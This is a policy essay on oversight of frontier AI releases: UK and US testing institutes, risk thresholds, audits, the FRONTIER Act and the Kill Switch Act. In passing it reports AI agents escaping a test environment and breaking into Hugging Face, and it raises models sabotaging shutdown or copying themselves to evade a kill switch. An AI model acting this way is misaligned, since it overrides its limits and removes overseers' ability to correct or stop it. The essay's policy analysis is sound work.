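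The administration then changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, the time between the two news reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

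If AISI receives a model after the public does, criminals can already use any jailbreak it finds, and the developer has to fix a product that is in use. A wait of a few weeks would be harmless if the developer also delayed its launch.

In 2024, a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 AI safety summit. Rowe notes in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access.

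### The US centre moves closer to the White House

CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026, has less money than AISI and is closer to the officials who negotiate with developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISI's director left within days of his appointment in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

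Officials reportedly ordered a pause in the centre's public reports in June. Congress began asking about the pause in August, and in November the AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Without those reports, outsiders cannot check the centre's methods, as they could check the token limits and weights in its DeepSeek evaluation.

Two unnamed former officials told the AP that staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The plan may go beyond informal reporting. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage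 the centre about six months earlier.

According to Axios, those same two offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so they would have a stake in the results of the tests they oversaw. Critics told the AP that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Nobody has publicly shown that this has happened, and it would be hard to detect with the reports halted.

Moving testers closer to the White House could give them more influence, because a finding is more likely to affect a release if the people with power over releases read it. An official told The Information that the centre had coordination problems with the Commerce Department and needed to be nearer to where decisions on AI were made. Others told the AP that the move could bring it more prominence and money. The centre could have influence over releases and keep its credibility if it published its results on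 a schedule that officials could not change, but the reported arrangement has no such protection.

### What the Commons committee recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI but calls for a legal framework around it. The MPs write that "AISI is not a regulator" and argue that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

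The committee identifies ten gaps in British law and recommends that the government close each of them. Three bear directly on release decisions:

- **Access.** The government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing.
- **Evidence before release.** Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
- **Power to stop.** The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.

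The committee thinks that elected ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, should make the final decision about which risks society accepts, rather than AISI's testers. It also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

Some of these powers would achieve more than others. A British order to halt a model could keep it from customers in Britain, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. The committee accepts that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. An order would do even less to restrict models with open weights.

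A right of access looks more practical, because a company that wants to sell in Britain would have a reason to comply. But it would not have fully solved September's problem, because Anthropic would have faced a British law requiring it to share a model and a White House request not to. The easiest way to avoid that conflict might have been to delay the British launch, which would at least have prevented the model from reaching British customers untested.

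The government has not committed to any of these powers. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan said it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, Burnham announced four principles for AI, including one that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and they do not yet bind anyone.

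### Would legal powers damage cooperation?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to OpenAI's 2025 account of giving AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse requests. Engineers can also tell testers informally where they think a system is weakest. If testers' findings could block a launch, the company's lawyers would probably want to read each message first, and testers might learn less.

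A government statement reproduced by Westminster Brief also defends AISI's record, calling it one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including Anthropic over Mythos. But "engaged with" could mean a full test or a few meetings, and the statement predates the withholding of Mythos 5.1.

A high cooperation rate can also hide the most important refusals. If developers volunteered nine models out of ten but withheld the most capable one, AISI might still miss most of the danger. Companies have the least reason to cooperate when they expect a finding that would be expensive to fix or would threaten a launch.

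September's events only partly support this criticism. AISI lost access as several powerful models were coming out, but the main cause seems to have been pressure from Washington, not a company trying to hide a bad result. The episode is better evidence that Britain depends on American goodwill than that developers avoid scrutiny.

Another proposal is to put testers inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that testing a model from outside reveals little about risks from a developer's internal systems, such as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Evaluators would have access to staff, documents and systems, much as employees do. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, and Burnham suggested that independent experts might work this way. Embedded testers would see much more, but a developer could still end the arrangement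 or ignore the results unless a law prevented it.

The EU offers a partial test of whether legal powers make companies less willing to share information voluntarily. Its AI Office has already used its new power to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies now tell the Office only what the law requires, the case for voluntary access will be stronger. So far, voluntary testing has worked best for flaws that the developer also wants to fix. It gives a government no way to act when the developer has seen the same evidence and still wants to release the model.

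## How much discretion should remain, and what could limit it?

A legal power to block releases would move some judgement from developers to officials, who can also be mistaken, rushed or biased. Someone has to use judgement at five points between a test and a decision, whoever holds the power.

| Judgement | Who usually makes it now | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Developer or government tester | CAISI limited hacking attempts to a million tokens, although scores keep rising well beyond that. |
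| Setting the bar | Developer | Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before it released Mythos 5. |
| Deciding that the evidence is enough | Developer | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking without proof, but wanted proof of autonomy. |
| Crediting safeguards | Developer | OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient with a 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreak tests. |
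| Choosing the remedy | Developer or government | Officials asked OpenAI to stagger a release but ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users. |

Ziosi and colleagues describe established risk management as a process in which an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept, before it identifies or measures any. AI companies have not always followed this order. Anthropic, for example, changed its threshold late.

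Developers have plenty of the technical knowledge needed to choose a test. But setting the threshold for an acceptable score means deciding how much danger other people should face, and developers have no special authority to decide that.

### Would fixed numbers be better?

The simplest limit on discretion is a numerical threshold. A law might bar companies from releasing a model that scores above 50% on a certain hacking test unless it has certain safeguards. Developers could plan for the rule years ahead. A safety team could hold up a launch by pointing to the score, without having to persuade executives, and officials would find it harder to treat a company they distrust more harshly than its rivals. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that companies have strong incentives to conclude afterwards that a risk was acceptable, and that committing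 to a limit beforehand makes this harder.

But Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that technical criteria suited to today's models will later have the wrong values at best and not apply at all at worst. Question sets on which strong models now score near the maximum are already out of date.

Developers can also aim at the number, even without cheating. Suppose a model's true score on the hacking test is 52%, and chance moves each result by about three points either way (one standard error). A single run has about a 25% chance of coming out below 50%. If the developer tests five slightly different versions and submits the lowest score, the chance rises to

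1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%

A rule that made developers report every run, or had someone else run the test on unseen questions, would largely prevent this.

A fixed score also doesn't measure safeguards. Two models may both score 60% on a hacking test, even if one is open to anyone and the other is available only to vetted banks. The law could add a second number for safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate, but that number would have the same weaknesses as the first.

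These objections are much stronger when regulators use a score to decide whether a company may release a model than when they use it to decide whether someone must take a closer look. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. A misleading score would then lead to a few weeks of unnecessary testing rather than keep a safe product off the market.

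Some industries, such as British nuclear power, set two risk limits and use judgement only for the risks in between. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. British law introduced this approach in 1974, and nuclear and maritime regulators have since adopted it. Critics find the middle category vague, but the limits make clear which cases fall into it.

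### From tolerated harm to a test score

A capability threshold is easier to defend if someone can say how much harm it is meant to prevent. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving one by first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then modelling how a capability leads to harm, and finally finding the capability level at which the modelled risk exceeds the limit.

The hypothetical developer from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most $10 million a year in extra losses from any one model's help with attacks on small firms. The extra loss is

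N × u × f × L

Here N is the number of successful attacks a year without the model (1,000), u is the increase that unrestricted use would cause, f is the share of the added attacks that safeguards fail to stop (10%), and L is the loss per attack ($200,000). Setting the result equal to $10 million gives

u = 10,000,000 / (1,000 × 0.1 × 200,000) = 0.5

The regulator can therefore tolerate a model that would increase successful attacks by up to 50% if its safeguards were off.

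The last step is to convert this increase into a test score. The developer estimated that a model passing 26 of the 40 exercises would increase attacks by 40%. If the increase is proportional to the number of exercises passed, a 50% increase corresponds to 32.5 exercises, so a model can pass at most 32 without exceeding the limit. The developer's model passed 26, so it could go on sale.

If someone published a jailbreak that completely defeated the safeguards, f would rise from 10% to 100%. The tolerable increase would fall to 5%, and the bar would fall from 32 exercises to 3. The same model would then cause $80 million in extra losses, eight times the limit. If f were instead a tenth of the original estimate, the bar would be 325 exercises. The test has only 40, so no model could reach the bar and the test would be pointless.

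Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in the number of attacks or the loss per attack would move the bar tenfold. Errors of that size are plausible. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the upper end of the confidence interval for the main result was about eleven times the lower end. Chance could shift the developer's score by only about six exercises in either direction, so a longer test would do little to show whether the model is too dangerous. The assumption that harm rises in proportion to the score is also doubtful, since a model might be of little use to criminals until it can finish a whole attack.

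Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They warn that a strict limit on estimated risk would reward companies for producing artificially low estimates. In the example, a developer that wanted a higher bar could argue that f was 5%.

The calculation is still worth publishing. It replaces an argument about whether help is "significant" with arguments about four quantities, which different people can supply. Criminologists know more than AI companies about how many attacks there are, and outside testers can estimate how many get past the safeguards. The tolerated loss is a political choice, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make it. A common unit such as dollars or deaths also lets readers check whether a company tolerates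 far more expected harm from biological misuse than from hacking. Separate capability thresholds can easily hide that difference.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

The US pre-release review gives the NSA director discretion over both the standard and how it is applied. The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the two. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access.

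The assessors would give officials less freedom to choose the test and interpret the results, and the criteria would make it harder to give political allies early access. An extra stage takes time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts.

The federation stresses that these centres don't depend on developers for funding, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but perhaps less willing to contradict a senior official determined to hold back a particular company's model. Publishing the criteria seems the better half of the proposal, because it would take few resources and wouldn't require anyone to contradict an official.

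### Audits, and who checks the auditors

Third-party audits mainly limit a developer's freedom to decide that its own evidence is enough and that its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures as well as confirming results on tests the company selected. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. They would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would expire when any of those assumptions stopped being true. For example, a finding that safeguards stop 90% of attacks would expire when someone published a jailbreak that defeated them.

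Audits require auditors' fees and staff time, and they risk exposing secrets to more people. Qualified auditors are also too scarce, and Brundage and colleagues worry that expanding the profession quickly could lower its quality. Their paper has contributors from METR, GovAI and several universities, though not all of them endorse every claim.

The main objection is that audits could turn into box-ticking, especially if a company can choose and pay an auditor who is easy to please. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent such shopping around, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and research into other ways of paying auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

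### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Each tier adds to the duties of the tier above it in the table.

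| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
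| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's practices are adequate |

Developers would still set their own thresholds. The compliance audit would resemble the one in Illinois, so it would only check whether developers keep their promises. The verifier has the more ambitious job of judging whether those promises are good enough.

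Under the standard it would apply, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The standard sets no numerical threshold. Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and carries a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. It would pass even if another $20 million of safeguards could halve the risk, whereas the "grossly disproportionate" test would require the company to spend the money. The Commerce Department could presumably correct this in the regulations the bill requires it to write.

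The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then says whether it considers the plan adequate. The verifier itself cannot stop a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, notes that the bill doesn't fix one testing method in law and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. King adds that verifiers would compete on their reputations, but he also says developers will avoid those that are slow or expensive. Developers might avoid strict verifiers too. The threat of losing a licence would have to outweigh the resulting pressure on verifiers to be lenient.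 Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix.

King also finds two gaps in the coverage. A company that spent $10 billion before earning much revenue would escape the top tier. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous. He suggests also covering models that score high enough on benchmarks chosen and updated by the Commerce Department. That would be a sensible use of a numerical trigger, because the score would determine only which models get scrutiny, not what happens to them.

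The main objections come from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, criticizes the bill for still letting developers weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model themselves. He also objects that it would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. ARI adds that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether an obligation in California's SB 53, which is already in force, counts as new.

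The sponsors want a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. They have already narrowed this part of the bill, after more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed an earlier draft. Delaying that part until the first verifiers are working would address one of ARI's objections with little downside, because the largest developers already have to comply with the state laws.

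The FRONTIER Act was still with two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's legislative tracker (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Who could order a model offline?

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined much as in California's SB 53. The Act would limit the choice of remedy, where officials currently have the most freedom. To issue a final order, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and give its factual basis, and the order would lapse after 90 days without a new finding. Every order would have to state what would end it, which Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic is not known to have done. Violating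 an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day.

The definition of catastrophic risk partly addresses shifting baselines. A developer can disregard information that people could easily get elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. So if Anthropic had tried to rely on that exclusion in June, showing that GPT-5.5 gave the same answers would not have been enough.

Even so, the bill might not have prevented the June order. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgement. Until a final order replaced it, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end before a judge saw it. The bill would make this procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could try to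 avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the one Lutnick gave, that foreign military intelligence agencies might use the model.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule any order. It wants these safeguards to apply whatever legal authority officials use. Otherwise, officials could avoid them by choosing an authority with weaker safeguards.

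A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser step after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or behaving in an unintended way that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The incident must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing, so even an alarming test score could not trigger an order. This protects companies that test honestly, but officials would have to wait for an incident before they could act under the bill.

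Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Supporters cited the break-in at Hugging Face (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). But OpenAI's models broke in while they were supposed to be taking a test, so a company in the same position could argue that the bill did not cover the incident.

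A sudden shutdown would also hurt businesses that depend on the model. Under the bill, the Secretary should first consider gentler measures, including a switch to an older version. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not pause the order, and disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. Semafor raises the main practical objection, that a capable model might copy itself or disable the switch to avoid being shut down.

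### Mandatory government testing

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft called for a law requiring the government to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) combines this with tests by the developer and qualified third parties, and with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Governments could first respond to the results by requesting more information, tests or safeguards. If those were not enough, they could restrict access to computing power or take stronger public control. Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that officials could also halt a release, a power Microsoft wants in place by mid-2027.

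Such a law would give developers less control over which tests are used and when the evidence is enough. It would also end the uncertainty over whether cooperation is voluntary. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argues that the industry cannot save itself and that companies are racing without rules (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). In autumn 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy for models above a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

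The government would need many more testers. King notes that the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's centre, ten times its reported budget. The final bill leaves the centre out. If the government made tests compulsory without funding enough staff, companies would have to wait or officials would have to approve models after a hasty review.

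A more serious objection is that officials could abuse the power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress fears favouritism under informal control, and this could be worse under a formal power with equally few limits. Microsoft proposes putting the tests "under the rule of law", which would help only if the law restrained officials as well as companies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure includes some restraints on officials, such as written reasons, time limits and conditions for lifting an order. A testing law could also require officials to state, before they see any results, which results would lead them to hold a model back.
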